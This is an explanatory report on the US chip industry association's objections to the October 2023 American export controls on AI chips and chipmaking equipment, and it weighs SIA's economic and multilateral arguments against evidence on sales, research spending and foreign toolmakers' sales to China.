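# The Semiconductor Industry Association's objections to the October 2023 US controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment

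## What the October 2023 rules changed and how SIA responded

On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips, mainly targeting China. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US chip industry's trade body, replied the same day that "overly broad, unilateral controls" could harm the American industry without making the country safer. It set out its case in two comment letters in January 2024. SIA says in its *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2023) that it represents 99% of the US industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of chip firms outside the United States.

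The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, issued the controls. An export licence is BIS's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad, and most goods don't need one. BIS can apply a list-based control, which requires a licence for any item that matches a description on a published list, whoever the buyer is. It can also apply an end-use control, which requires a licence because of what the buyer will do with the item, even if the item is not on a list. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of either approval or denial, and an exporter facing a presumption of denial should expect to lose the sale.

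These powers extend beyond the US border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on the new rules, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), lists authority over certain foreign-made goods and over the activities of US persons. This reach matters because American firms design most of the chips in question and factories in Taiwan make them.

### The October 2022 test and how Nvidia passed it

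BIS first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. The October 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that reached two limits at once. The first was a computing performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The second was a bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, according to *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023), a briefing from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

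Bandwidth was a reasonable criterion because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at a time, and those chips have to pass results to one another constantly. But the control applied only to chips that reached both limits, so a designer could avoid it by keeping a chip below either one.

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, avoided the licence requirement by slowing the links between its chips. The datasheet for its A100 lists 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 is 4,992, just over the limit for processing power. The A100's links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second, which reaches the second limit, so it required a licence. For the Chinese market, Nvidia released the A800, whose datasheet lists the same 312 trillion operations but links of 400 gigabytes per second. Adding 64 for the connection to the host computer gives 464, which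 is below 600, so the A800 did not require a licence.

Nvidia then took the same approach with its next generation of chips. The H800 matched the H100's speed on the arithmetic that AI training uses, but its links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. CSIS described the A800 as a top seller in China until the rules changed again.

### Total processing performance and performance density

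The October 2023 rule on advanced chips (the chip rule) dropped the bandwidth test. There is a small muddle about this in the rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023): in one reply to commenters BIS wrote that it was retaining the parameter, but the legal text that defines a controlled chip contains no bandwidth limit, and the press release announced its removal. Two measures now decide a chip's status. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

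TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third, a basic step in AI arithmetic. Datasheets conventionally count that step as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula. An exporter can therefore multiply the datasheet figure by the bit length. If the chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The exporter adds up all the processing units on the chip and ignores the inflated speeds that manufacturers quote for data full of zeros.

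The second measure is new:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The applicable die area is the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic silicon that has non-planar transistors, the raised three-dimensional kind that advanced factories produce.

From these two numbers BIS built two groups of controlled chips, and it treats chips that their makers design or market for data centres more strictly than others. For a shipment to China the result looks like this:

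| Group | Limits | Data-centre chips | Other chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial | Advance notice to BIS if TPP is 4,800 or more; otherwise exempt |
| Lower | TPP from 2,400 to under 4,800 with density from 1.6 to under 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS | Exempt |

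Nvidia's A100 and A800 both have a TPP of 4,992, which is enough to put them in the upper group. Their density would also put them there, since both have a die of 826 square millimetres and 4,992 ÷ 826 is about 6.04. The A800's slower links no longer make any difference. The H800 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times the limit.

Deleting the bandwidth test would have been enough to catch the A800. BIS added the density test to block the next workaround, in which a buyer orders more of a smaller chip. If the A100 were cut into three, for example, each piece would have a TPP of 1,664 and an area of about 275 square millimetres. A TPP limit of 4,800 on its own would allow all three, and the buyer could recombine them in a data centre. Under the chip rule, each piece still falls in the upper group because its TPP is above 1,600 and its density is still 6.04.

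A data-centre chip can still escape the control, but it needs a large area of silicon for its performance. A chip with a TPP of 2,300 has to keep its density below 3.2, which takes more than 719 square millimetres, nearly nine-tenths of the A100's area for less than half of its performance. From a TPP of 2,400 upward, the density has to stay below 1.6, which takes more than 1,500 square millimetres.

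### The rest of the package

The chip rule also changed who needs a licence. A company with its headquarters in China, in Macau or in any other place under a US arms embargo now needs one for these chips wherever in the world it operates, and so does any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in, say, Singapore could no longer buy what its parent could not. (How an exporter is supposed to establish where a customer is headquartered became one of SIA's complaints.)

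BIS also expanded the controls from China and Macau, which the October 2022 rule had covered, to more than 40 countries. For Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial. For the others, which are on its lists because of concerns about national security or missile technology, it applies a presumption of approval unless the buyer is owned by a company from an embargoed country. BIS presented the licences for this second group mainly as a way to track where chips go, because it had reports of buyers diverting them to China through third countries.

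Less powerful chips may qualify for License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). An exporter with a written purchase order notifies BIS before the first shipment to China or another embargoed destination. BIS and the other export-control agencies then have 25 days to decide whether the sale may go ahead under the exception or needs a full licence. Sales for military use do not qualify. Ordinary consumer chips are not controlled if their TPP is under 4,800, so the only consumer chips that require notice are a small number of high-end gaming chips.

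A companion rule (the equipment rule) covered chipmaking machines. The October 2022 rule had already required licences for items bound for Chinese factories that make advanced chips: logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors, and memory chips beyond set densities. The equipment rule added more types of machine to the control list and extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to the 21 other countries under an arms embargo. It also narrowed and clarified the limits on what US persons may do to help such factories, largely by writing BIS's earlier guidance into the regulations. CSIS noted that the newly listed machines were not under multilateral control, so the United States was acting ahead of its allies. On the same day, BIS added 13 Chinese companies involved in chip development to its Entity List, which names parties that exporters may supply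 only under licence.

BIS justified the rules on military grounds, arguing that the most advanced AI models can help design weapons of mass destruction, speed up battlefield decisions and guide hypersonic missiles, and that China means to use such models to overtake the armed forces of the United States and its allies. BIS wrote that it had learned in the year since the first rule that chips below the old limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It said it had also seen credible reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad.

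BIS applied the controls to commercial buyers as well as the Chinese military because, it said, China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian technology also serves the armed forces, makes it very hard for an exporter or the government to tell which sales are purely civil. Much of its disagreement with SIA depends on this claim. If BIS is right, a control can be narrowed only by limiting the products it covers, and officials thought they had done that. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised to protect security while "minimizing any unintended impact on trade flows".

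### SIA's response, from October 2022 to January 2024

The Semiconductor Industry Association's initial response to the controls was mild. Its two-sentence *SIA Statement on New Export Controls* (2022), released the day of the first rule, said that SIA was assessing the impact and working on compliance. SIA said it understood the security goal and asked the government to apply the rules "in a targeted way" and together with international partners. It did not claim that the rules were too broad.

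The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) filed its formal comments on the October 2022 rule on 13 January 2023. It called the rules "unprecedented in scope and detail" in a summary that the trade news site EMSNow republished as *SIA Comments*. SIA wanted controls to target specific items, to be coordinated with other countries, and to have industry's input before they were written.

By the summer of 2023 the industry expected BIS to impose further controls, and its leaders were trying to prevent them. The chief executives of Intel and Nvidia had travelled to China and argued in public against more restrictions. On 17 July, with a group of chip executives about to visit Washington, SIA released its *SIA Statement on Potential Additional Government Restrictions on Semiconductors* (2023), its bluntest publication of the episode. SIA argued that losing access to the Chinese market would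 undercut the aims of the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. It asked the US and Chinese governments to ease tensions, and urged the administration to "refrain from further restrictions" until it had consulted industry and outside experts more fully on whether the existing and planned controls were narrow, clear, consistently applied and fully coordinated with allies.

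Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded the next day. In the committee's *McCaul Statement Ahead of Chip CEOs Efforts to Stop U.S. Export Controls* (2023), he backed the Democratic administration's October 2022 rule, said updating it was vital, and told the White House to "put national security ahead of commercial interests". So Republican pressure was pushing BIS to do more.

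BIS went ahead with the new rules after some consultation. In the preamble to the chip rule, it answered 43 public comments on the earlier rule, and it reported working extensively with its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts, on the new chip limits. But it issued both October rules as interim final rules, without publishing a proposal first. Such rules take effect while the agency is still collecting comments and may yet amend them. Most of the chip rule took effect on 17 November 2023.

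SIA's four-sentence statement of 17 October is more careful than the headline phrase suggests. SIA issued it on the morning of the announcement, and said in the first sentence that it was still evaluating the impact. It gave no estimate of losses. In the second sentence, SIA accepted the need to protect national security and described a healthy chip industry as part of that goal. If one accepts that, damage to the industry is also damage to national security.

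SIA makes its argument in the third sentence. "Overly broad" and "unilateral" are separate complaints, the first about how much the controls cover and the second about whether other countries apply them too. According to SIA, such controls would do harm because they "encourage overseas customers to look elsewhere", an economic claim it later developed at length. The sentence is about this kind of control in general. SIA never explicitly wrote that the 17 October rules were overly broad or unilateral, but the implication was clear.

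In the fourth sentence of its statement, SIA makes its only request, for closer coordination with allies and a level playing field "for all companies". This addresses its concern about "unilateral" controls but offers no remedy for "overly broad" ones. SIA did not ask BIS to withdraw the rules or raise any threshold.

SEMI, the association for the global electronics manufacturing supply chain, with more than 3,000 member companies, issued its own statement that day. SEMI (2023) warned of "the risks of unilateral and broad controls", using nearly the same pair of adjectives as SIA, and made no requests. SEMI said it would continue to evaluate the consequences and report them to the administration.

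SIA made its detailed case during the comment period. BIS had set a deadline of 18 December 2023, but a Federal Register notice, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, extended it to 17 January 2024 to give commenters time to study the rules and benefit from BIS's public briefings on them. SIA filed on the last day, with one letter for each rule. SIA's chip letter (2024) runs to 21 pages and combines a general argument about both rules with requests on particular clauses of the chip rule. SIA's equipment letter (2024) addresses the equipment rule.

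SIA did not name the A800 or the H800 in its October statement, or ask that Nvidia be allowed to sell them in China again. It also did not do so in the chip letter's sections on the performance limits and License Exception NAC, where such a request would belong. The closest it came was proposing to open NAC to more data-centre chips with a TPP below 4,800. The A800 has a TPP of 4,992, so it would still have needed a licence.

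## How SIA says broad controls weaken the US industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) warned in October 2023 that broad controls would send customers elsewhere, but it didn't explain why that would matter to anyone except the companies losing the orders. It gave three reasons in January 2024, in general comments on both rules, and supported some much better than others. SIA argued that foreign sales pay for the research that keeps American chips ahead, that complicated rules put off even customers they don't cover, and that controls on weaker chips give Chinese makers a home market large enough to justify serious investment.

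### Foreign sales and research budgets

SIA put overseas markets at more than 80% of US chip sales, and China alone at 35% in 2022. Its April 2024 letter gave the overseas share as 75% without explaining the change. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023) gave similar estimates from an industry survey, with 30–40% of US firms' sales shipped to China and about 25% to the United States. So the government agreed that China was the industry's largest market.

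Many of the chips shipped to China, though, go into phones and computers that factories there assemble for foreign brands. *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan 2020), a study that SIA commissioned from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), counted only what Chinese device makers bought, which came to $49 billion, or 22% of US chip revenue in 2018. That figure includes chips of every kind, while the chip rule restricts a small class of powerful processors. The rule therefore put only part of the 22% at risk, and SIA did not estimate how much.

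BCG calls the link between sales and research the "virtuous innovation cycle". Designing an advanced chip costs about the same no matter how many are sold, so a company that sells worldwide can afford more research than one that sells to a single country. Research produces better chips, which bring a larger market share and higher margins, and these pay for more research. In 2018 US firms spent about 17% of revenue on research and earned a gross margin of 62%, 11 percentage points above the rest of the world. Their home market was less than a quarter of global demand. Losing foreign customers would reverse the cycle by leaving US firms with less money for research.

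BCG's example of a downward spiral is telecoms equipment. Between 2000 and 2005, after the dot-com crash, the combined revenue of Lucent, Nortel and Motorola fell by 45%. They kept spending 12% of revenue on research, so their annual research budget fell from $12 billion to $6.7 billion. European and Chinese competitors overtook them, and the United States no longer has a supplier of radio equipment for mobile networks. Such a spiral can therefore happen, but this one began only after a collapse in demand cut the firms' revenue by nearly half.

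SIA also quoted the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as acknowledging that such controls, because they shrink the market a company can sell to, "may reduce…funds available for corporate R&D". The missing words are "revenue opportunities of companies that produce controlled products, in turn reducing". BIS was writing about the makers of controlled products, but SIA's shortened version reads like a remark about the whole industry. BIS did accept that controls can reduce research funding. However, SIA left out the next sentence, in which BIS suggested a tax credit for research in the affected areas. If a control reduces research budgets, Congress can use such a credit to make up the loss without changing the control.

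Varas and Varadarajan forecast how large the drain might be in two cases, each covering the three to five years after March 2020. In the milder case, the restrictions of the time stayed in place, US firms lost every sale to Huawei and other companies on the Entity List, and other Chinese buyers began to hedge. In the harsher case, the US government banned all chip sales to China. The table compares these forecasts with the 2024 figures in the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 Factbook* (2025) and the 2025 figures from SIA's director of market research, LaRocca (2026), in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*.

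| US firms | 2018 | BCG, milder case | BCG, full ban | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world chip sales | 48% | 40% | 30% | 50.4% | 53.4% |
| Sales | $226bn | $190bn | $143bn | $318bn | $425bn |
| Research spending | $40bn | $30–35bn | $16–28bn | $70bn | $77bn |

US firms gained share where BCG had them losing it, and 53.4% is their highest since 1984. (The research figures are only loosely comparable, because BCG counted the 20 largest firms.)

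This result counts against the forecast but doesn't refute the mechanism. BCG did not model the rules that BIS later wrote, which go further than its milder case on AI chips but stop far short of a full ban. People who worry about research funding still tend to focus on a full ban. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank on technology policy, estimated that one would reduce sales by about $77 billion and research spending by $14 billion, or 24%. ITIF also acknowledged that the actual controls are limited.

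The AI boom could also be hiding losses elsewhere in the industry, such as those of an analogue chipmaker that has lost its customers in Shenzhen. SIA's figures for 2024 show a narrow boom, with world sales of logic chips, which include AI processors, up 20.8% and sales of analogue chips down 1.9%. The US market share could also mislead in the other direction, by falling for reasons that have nothing to do with export rules. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, expects world chip revenue to grow by 92% in 2026, to $1.6 trillion, with memory accounting for more than half. South Korean firms lead in memory, so the US share may well fall that year. It was also slipping before the 2022 rule. According to SIA's *The Growing Challenge of Semiconductor Design Leadership* (2022), the US share of revenue from chip design dropped from over 50% in 2015 to 46% in 2020.

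Still, the boom has weakened a premise of the argument, BCG's view that US firms depended on foreign markets because home demand was too small. American cloud companies have since begun buying AI chips in huge quantities, and sales in the Americas grew by 45% in 2024. By 2025 foreign customers supplied just over 70% of the US industry's revenue, according to Opportimes' *How important is the semiconductor industry in the United States?* (2026).

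Research spending also follows revenue less closely than BCG assumed. In 2025 US firms' sales rose by about $107 billion, but their research spending rose by only about $7 billion. Losing a few billion dollars in China therefore need not cut research budgets in proportion, although budgets may catch up with sales later, and companies may be quicker to cut research spending than to raise it. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined the research spending, patent filings and earnings calls of 30 leading US and allied chip firms since 2017 and found no substantial evidence of harm so far.

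In its April 2024 letter, SIA cited a 14% fall in US chip exports in 2023, to $52.7 billion, as a sign of damage. But world chip sales also fell that year, by about 8%, as electronics makers worked through surplus stock. US exports recovered to $57 billion in 2024, under tighter rules, though they stayed below the $61.1 billion of 2022. Export statistics are also a poor measure of the chip rule's effect, because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan and many never pass through a US port. China's falling share of world chip sales is better evidence. SIA put that share at 31% for 2022. Its *2025 Factbook* gives two inconsistent figures for 2024, one of 24% and one that works out at 29%, but both are lower than the 2022 figure. SIA attributes the drop in shipments partly to export controls and partly to faster growth elsewhere.

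### Customers who avoid American parts

SIA says broad controls lead to "design-out," in which foreign customers redesign their products to leave out American parts. BIS claims authority over some foreign-made goods that depend on US technology, so a German machine builder that uses an American chip can't be sure a future rule won't stop it from selling the finished machine to China. It can avoid that risk by buying a comparable chip from a non-American supplier. SIA wrote that many foreign customers, including some the rules did not directly affect, were already leaving out American parts for fear of "tainting" their products.

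The claim is plausible, but SIA offered almost no evidence for it. It neither named nor counted any lost customers. It cited machine tools and satellites as industries to learn from, but did not say what had happened to them. When SIA repeated the claim in April 2025, it cited press reports that Alibaba Cloud was launching AI models overseas and that Huawei had a new data centre in Egypt. Both are Chinese companies that would presumably seek business abroad under any US policy. Evidence is hard to get, however, because customers rarely announce why they drop a supplier, and the lost sales show up only when the redesigned product ships.

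BCG did estimate the losses from one version of design-out. In its milder case, US firms stood to lose $36 billion in annual revenue, of which $8 billion would come from the bans on listed companies and $19 billion from other Chinese firms changing suppliers as a precaution. The estimates depend on how readily buyers switch, and BCG assumed that they don't switch at all where US firms hold more than 90% of the world market. US firms held more than that share in graphics processors, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. So BCG's model supports a complaint about broad controls much better than a complaint about controls on AI chips.

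The most careful evidence comes from Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They studied how American suppliers fare when BIS adds one of their Chinese customers to the Entity List or a similar list. They found 92 listed Chinese entities with identifiable suppliers in a commercial database of supply relationships. From three years before each listing to three years after, they compared these suppliers with firms in the same industry and size bracket that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

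The affected suppliers pulled back from China much further than the law required. They ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and formed 60–68% fewer new ones. They did not replace the lost customers at home or in friendly countries within three years. Their revenue, profitability and employment fell relative to the comparison firms, although their capital spending did not fall significantly. Across 250 events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers, share prices also fell about 2.5% more than market movements would explain. That comes to $857 million for the average supplier and $130 billion in total.

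SIA had complained of a "chilling effect" on products outside the rules, and the study found a large one, though not quite the one SIA described. SIA blames nervous customers, while Crosignani and colleagues suspect that the suppliers themselves grew cautious, because an American exporter can be liable if its customer passes the goods on to a listed company. The study also differs in scope, since it covers bans on named companies across several industries, and a technical threshold for AI chips may work differently. If Japanese or German buyers were designing out American parts, one would expect the suppliers' share of customers from the European Union or the rest of Asia to fall, but the researchers found no significant change. This is only weak evidence against SIA, because a count of relationships would miss a customer that stayed and bought less.

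### A protected market for Chinese chipmakers

In its argument about weaker chips, SIA gives a security reason for setting the threshold high. SIA argues that if Washington bans only the very best chips, a Chinese rival has little commercial reason to develop them, because the investment is daunting, the technology keeps advancing and few such chips are sold. The rival stays in what SIA calls "follower" mode. In SIA's view, if Washington lowers the threshold, Chinese buyers have to find mid-range chips at home as well, and a local maker can count on orders that Nvidia would otherwise have won.

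SIA also applied the argument to legacy chips, the older designs used in cars and appliances, where it is much weaker. The chip rule does not stop US firms from selling legacy chips to China, so it cannot have closed that market to them. SIA's case on legacy chips does, however, rest partly on the equipment rule and its effect on Chinese toolmakers. In the assessment that SIA quoted, BIS blamed the threat of below-market legacy chips on Chinese subsidies, an estimated $150 billion over a decade. Companies that BIS surveyed suggested tariffs or more export controls as the remedy.

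SIA cited Huawei as proof of Chinese progress. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, and that processor was well beyond what the controls were meant to allow. But BIS had put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, and the analysis firm TechInsights had found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine by July 2022, three months before the October 2022 rule. A threshold for AI chips therefore can't explain the phone. The phone does fit a looser form of SIA's theory fairly well, because Huawei lost its supplier in Taiwan and became a captive customer for SMIC.

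A protected market does not appear to have made Chinese AI chips plentiful so far. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who argues for stronger controls, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1–2% of the roughly 6.89 million for its American competition. Counting in B300 equivalents adjusts for quality as well as quantity. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports rising use of Chinese AI processors and a more urgent, better-coordinated push for independence, which can be true even if output remains far below the American level. SIA's argument assumes that Chinese makers mainly lack customers and money. If they instead lack chipmaking machines, which the equipment rule restricts, a protected market will increase their orders much more than their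 output.

Nvidia's recent sales to China offer a rough test of SIA's argument. After October 2023 Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese buyers, with a TPP of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold. Chinese buyers bought $4.6 billion worth in the quarter to April 2025. That month the US government began to require a licence for the H20 too, the kind of extension to less powerful chips that SIA had warned about, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. The government relented in July and granted some licences in August, but sales did not recover. Chinese officials had by then questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it, and Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the quarter to October. It blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China.

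In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, and in January 2026 BIS changed its licensing policy to match. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), the change raised the best exportable performance from a level that newer chips surpassed in 2020 to one they surpassed in 2024. In late February Nvidia still had no revenue from these sales and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

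SIA could fairly take this as a warning that US companies won't regain a market once they lose it. But the Chinese government did much to close this one. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly complained of too few advanced chips, so there was demand. Beijing was apparently willing to leave its own AI companies short of chips to keep orders for domestic makers, and a government with that priority would probably have pushed American chips out eventually anyway.

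The priority is older than the controls. In 2014 China's State Council set the goal of leading in every segment of the chip industry by 2030, and the Made in China 2025 plan called for domestic suppliers to meet 70% of the country's needs by 2025. Governments in China had committed around $120 billion to the plan by the time Varas and Varadarajan wrote, and the two expected it to reduce US firms' market share by 2 to 5 points even if Washington did nothing. SIA can plausibly argue that US controls sped up China's effort, but not that they caused all of it.

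### Lost revenue and lost leadership

Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge is a clear case of harm to a firm. Analysts can measure such harm by estimating what the firm would have sold without the rule, or by comparing it with a similar firm that the rule did not affect, as Crosignani and colleagues did. Measurement is harder during a boom. When factories cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand, a seller that cannot ship a chip to Shanghai can sell it in Texas instead and lose little. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had made it for China.

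Whether the controls harm US leadership depends on how they change the gap between the United States and its rivals. A rule that costs American firms money can still widen that gap if it hurts Chinese developers more. SIA counts the revenue from a sale but not the benefit to the buyer. In 2025 US chip firms spent about 18% of revenue on research. At that rate, selling $1 billion of AI chips to China funds about $180 million of American research and gives Chinese developers $1 billion worth of the computing power that BIS wants to limit. BIS told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that combining chip subsidies at home with controls abroad is the best policy for protecting security and promoting American leadership. Crosignani and colleagues found that export controls had costs for US firms, but they also cite a model in which comprehensive chip restrictions could leave the United States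 better off.

SIA would reply that the harm takes time to appear. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* tends to support this view, accepting that the controls have hurt Chinese chip production but warning that lost market share could erode American competitiveness over time. That is consistent with finding no damage to research so far. A few years of Chinese chip shortages would be very valuable if the AI systems of those years matter as much to military power as BIS expects, but much less so if China emerges with chips it can sell to everyone else.

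## Why SIA objected to acting without allies

An export control can keep China short of something only if China can't buy it elsewhere. In its equipment letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) argued that China can buy many chipmaking machines elsewhere. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, but ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. Together the five supply an estimated 80–85% of the world's chipmaking equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP's bipartisan October 2025 report on their sales to China. A unilateral US control restricts the American firms but leaves ASML and Tokyo Electron free to sell.

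### One list, different rules

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan had agreed on a list of advanced machines that would need a licence for export to China, and Japan added such machines to its control list in July 2023. SIA accepted this as progress but objected to the additional US end-use controls, which it called "completely unilateral". These controls apply even to machines and parts that are not on the agreed list.

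These controls require exporters to get a US licence to send any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, for making chips in a Chinese building that produces advanced chips. Exporters also need a licence to send anything on the US control list to a Chinese company developing its own chipmaking machines. US persons need a licence to ship or service foreign-made goods for an advanced Chinese factory, or to supply the newly listed types of machine from abroad.

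A list of controlled machines can't separate advanced chipmaking from older production well, because many machines are used for both. If BIS listed them all, American firms would need a licence to supply them to any Chinese factory, including those that make chips for washing machines. An end-use control lets firms keep supplying those factories while BIS blocks sales to advanced ones. This is a narrower control, which SIA generally wanted, but it is much harder to align with allies, because they have to agree on which factories count as advanced as well as which machines to control.

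The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2023) had pointed out in its comments on the October 2022 rule that Dutch and Japanese laws let those governments control unlisted goods and services. Such "catch-all" powers date from the early 1990s, when the United States and its allies wanted to stop their citizens from helping with weapons of mass destruction. By SIA's account, no ally had used these powers against advanced chip factories in China, and none had an equivalent of the US Entity List.

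### An unlisted machine for an advanced factory

Suppose a Chinese factory that makes 7-nanometre chips wants an older type of etching machine that isn't on the agreed list. Lam Research has to apply to BIS for a licence because of where the machine is going, and normally faces a presumption of denial. By SIA's account, its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron can ship the machine without applying for one, and so can suppliers in the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Israel. They can also service the machine, and chip factories depend on toolmakers for maintenance.

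SIA concluded that the control fails because the factory gets its machine anyway, while the foreign competitor earns money that Lam would otherwise have had for research. SIA wrote that competitors invest "every dollar" gained this way in research, which can't be literally true, though some of the money surely goes there. It is less certain that the factory gets its machine anyway, because the foreign machine has to be about as good as the American one and the competitor has to be able to build more of them. SIA didn't name any machine that met these conditions. It also overstated the restriction on US firms when it wrote that they were "unable to export" such equipment. They need a licence, and BIS has granted licences for sales to SMIC even since putting it on the Entity List.

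In one respect, BIS widened the gap between American and foreign firms. The equipment rule exempts individual Americans from the limits on support if they work for a company based in the United States or a close ally. BIS wanted to remove a reason for allied companies to avoid hiring Americans. An American engineer at Tokyo Electron may service a machine in an advanced Chinese factory. An American engineer at Lam has the same personal exemption, but Lam is itself a US person and still needs a licence.

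The controls also affect American firms that sell parts to foreign toolmakers. BIS advised that a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its part will go into a foreign machine "destined for" a restricted use in China, even if it ships the part to, say, Germany. SIA objected that a part's end use had usually meant being built into a machine, after which the part no longer existed as a separate product. BIS's reading gives a German toolmaker another reason to design its machines without American parts. SIA asked whether BIS meant to apply the same reading to its other export rules.

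### What SIA wanted instead

SIA argued that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 supported its position. In the act, Congress found that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are generally less effective. The act also requires the president to "seek to secure the cooperation of other governments" in imposing consistent controls, and it requires continuing evaluation of controls so that they don't damage US technological leadership. SIA described its request for multilateral controls as "a statutory requirement". This overstates the law, which requires the president to seek cooperation "to the extent possible" and doesn't require allies to agree before the US imposes a control. BIS interpreted the act as allowing it to move first when national security requires it.

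SIA asked that participating countries control the same items, offer the same licence exceptions, follow the same licensing policy and adopt the same end-user and end-use controls. It also asked for a "no undercut" rule, so that one country can't license a sale that another has denied. The licensing requests matter as much as the shared list, because if the US and Japan both require a licence to export a machine but only Japan grants it, the American firm is no better off than if Japan had no controls.

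In January 2023 SIA had also proposed that, if the allies would not adopt similar controls, BIS should approve licences for civil uses wherever a comparable foreign product was available. BIS largely adopted this proposal in October 2023, when it introduced a presumption of approval where a foreign-made item outside US jurisdiction performs the same function as the American one.

SIA appreciated the "spirit" of the change but thought it inadequate because an American firm still had to apply and collect documents from its customer, while a foreign competitor did not. This alone, SIA said, put buyers off. It wrote that many companies had waited years for licences and would have to prepare thousands of applications, but it gave no further figures. BIS had already answered a similar complaint, saying that an exporter can apply before it has a purchase order and that a licence generally lasts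 four years, during which goods can ship as fast as before. That would help a firm with a regular customer and predictable orders, though much less if the first approval took years.

SIA also suggested that the end-use controls were arguably unnecessary now that BIS had listed the most advanced equipment. This is its weakest point, because an advanced factory also needs many machines that aren't on the list.

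American firms also compete with one another, and SIA complained that BIS could accidentally favour one over another. A device maker that has designed one supplier's chip into its product rarely pays to add a second supplier. If BIS licenses one company's chip months before a rival's comparable chip, the first company may keep the business permanently. SIA asked BIS to fast-track licences for comparable products, ideally with the same effective date. It also asked for a public register of licensed products, since companies knew what had been licensed only from rumours and market research. BIS must by law keep some licensing information confidential unless it finds that release is in the national interest. SIA proposed listing products by category and key features, which might avoid naming the applicants, although they wouldn't be hard to guess in a market with three or four suppliers.

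SIA's smaller requests mostly concerned American and allied toolmakers that have parts made in China. BIS had given them a temporary general licence until the end of 2025 to keep sending less sensitive items to Chinese suppliers that work at their direction. SIA wanted the licence to cover some newly controlled items, and a written document to count as sufficient proof of who was directing the work. It also asked for exemptions for upgrades to machines built by American or allied companies, and for mass-market goods such as laptops, which any Chinese toolmaker can buy from a non-American brand.

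### Whether foreign toolmakers filled the gap

Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five large toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee also found that ASML and Tokyo Electron had greatly increased their sales to Chinese companies under US restrictions as Washington tightened its rules on American firms. SemiWiki, a trade site that summarised the investigation, reported that the two companies' sales to restricted buyers had tripled to $4.21 billion in 2024, while the American firms' sales to such buyers had fallen by 56% to $786 million. The committee concluded that US controls had created "an unlevel playing field", a complaint SIA had made in almost the same words.

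These figures show the gap between the rules, but not how much business American firms lost because of it. ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Its competitors are the Japanese firms Canon and Nikon, and no American toolmaker sells a rival machine, so an ASML sale to a restricted factory takes nothing directly from Lam. Only Tokyo Electron's part of the $4.21 billion could have replaced American sales, and the combined figure doesn't show how large that part was. The percentages imply that American firms lost about $1 billion in sales to restricted buyers while ASML and Tokyo Electron gained about $2.8 billion, so most of the foreign gain can't have come from sales the American firms lost.

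American firms also did well in China overall. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of worldwide revenue from Chinese state-owned companies more than doubled at each of the five toolmakers. The committee suspected that Lam had made up for some lost sales to restricted companies by supplying newer stand-in firms that the US had not yet restricted. Some of the toolmakers acknowledged that they didn't need the Chinese market for long-term growth, which counts against SIA's argument about research money. Foreign firms' sales to restricted companies dipped slightly in early 2025, though the committee had data for only part of the year.

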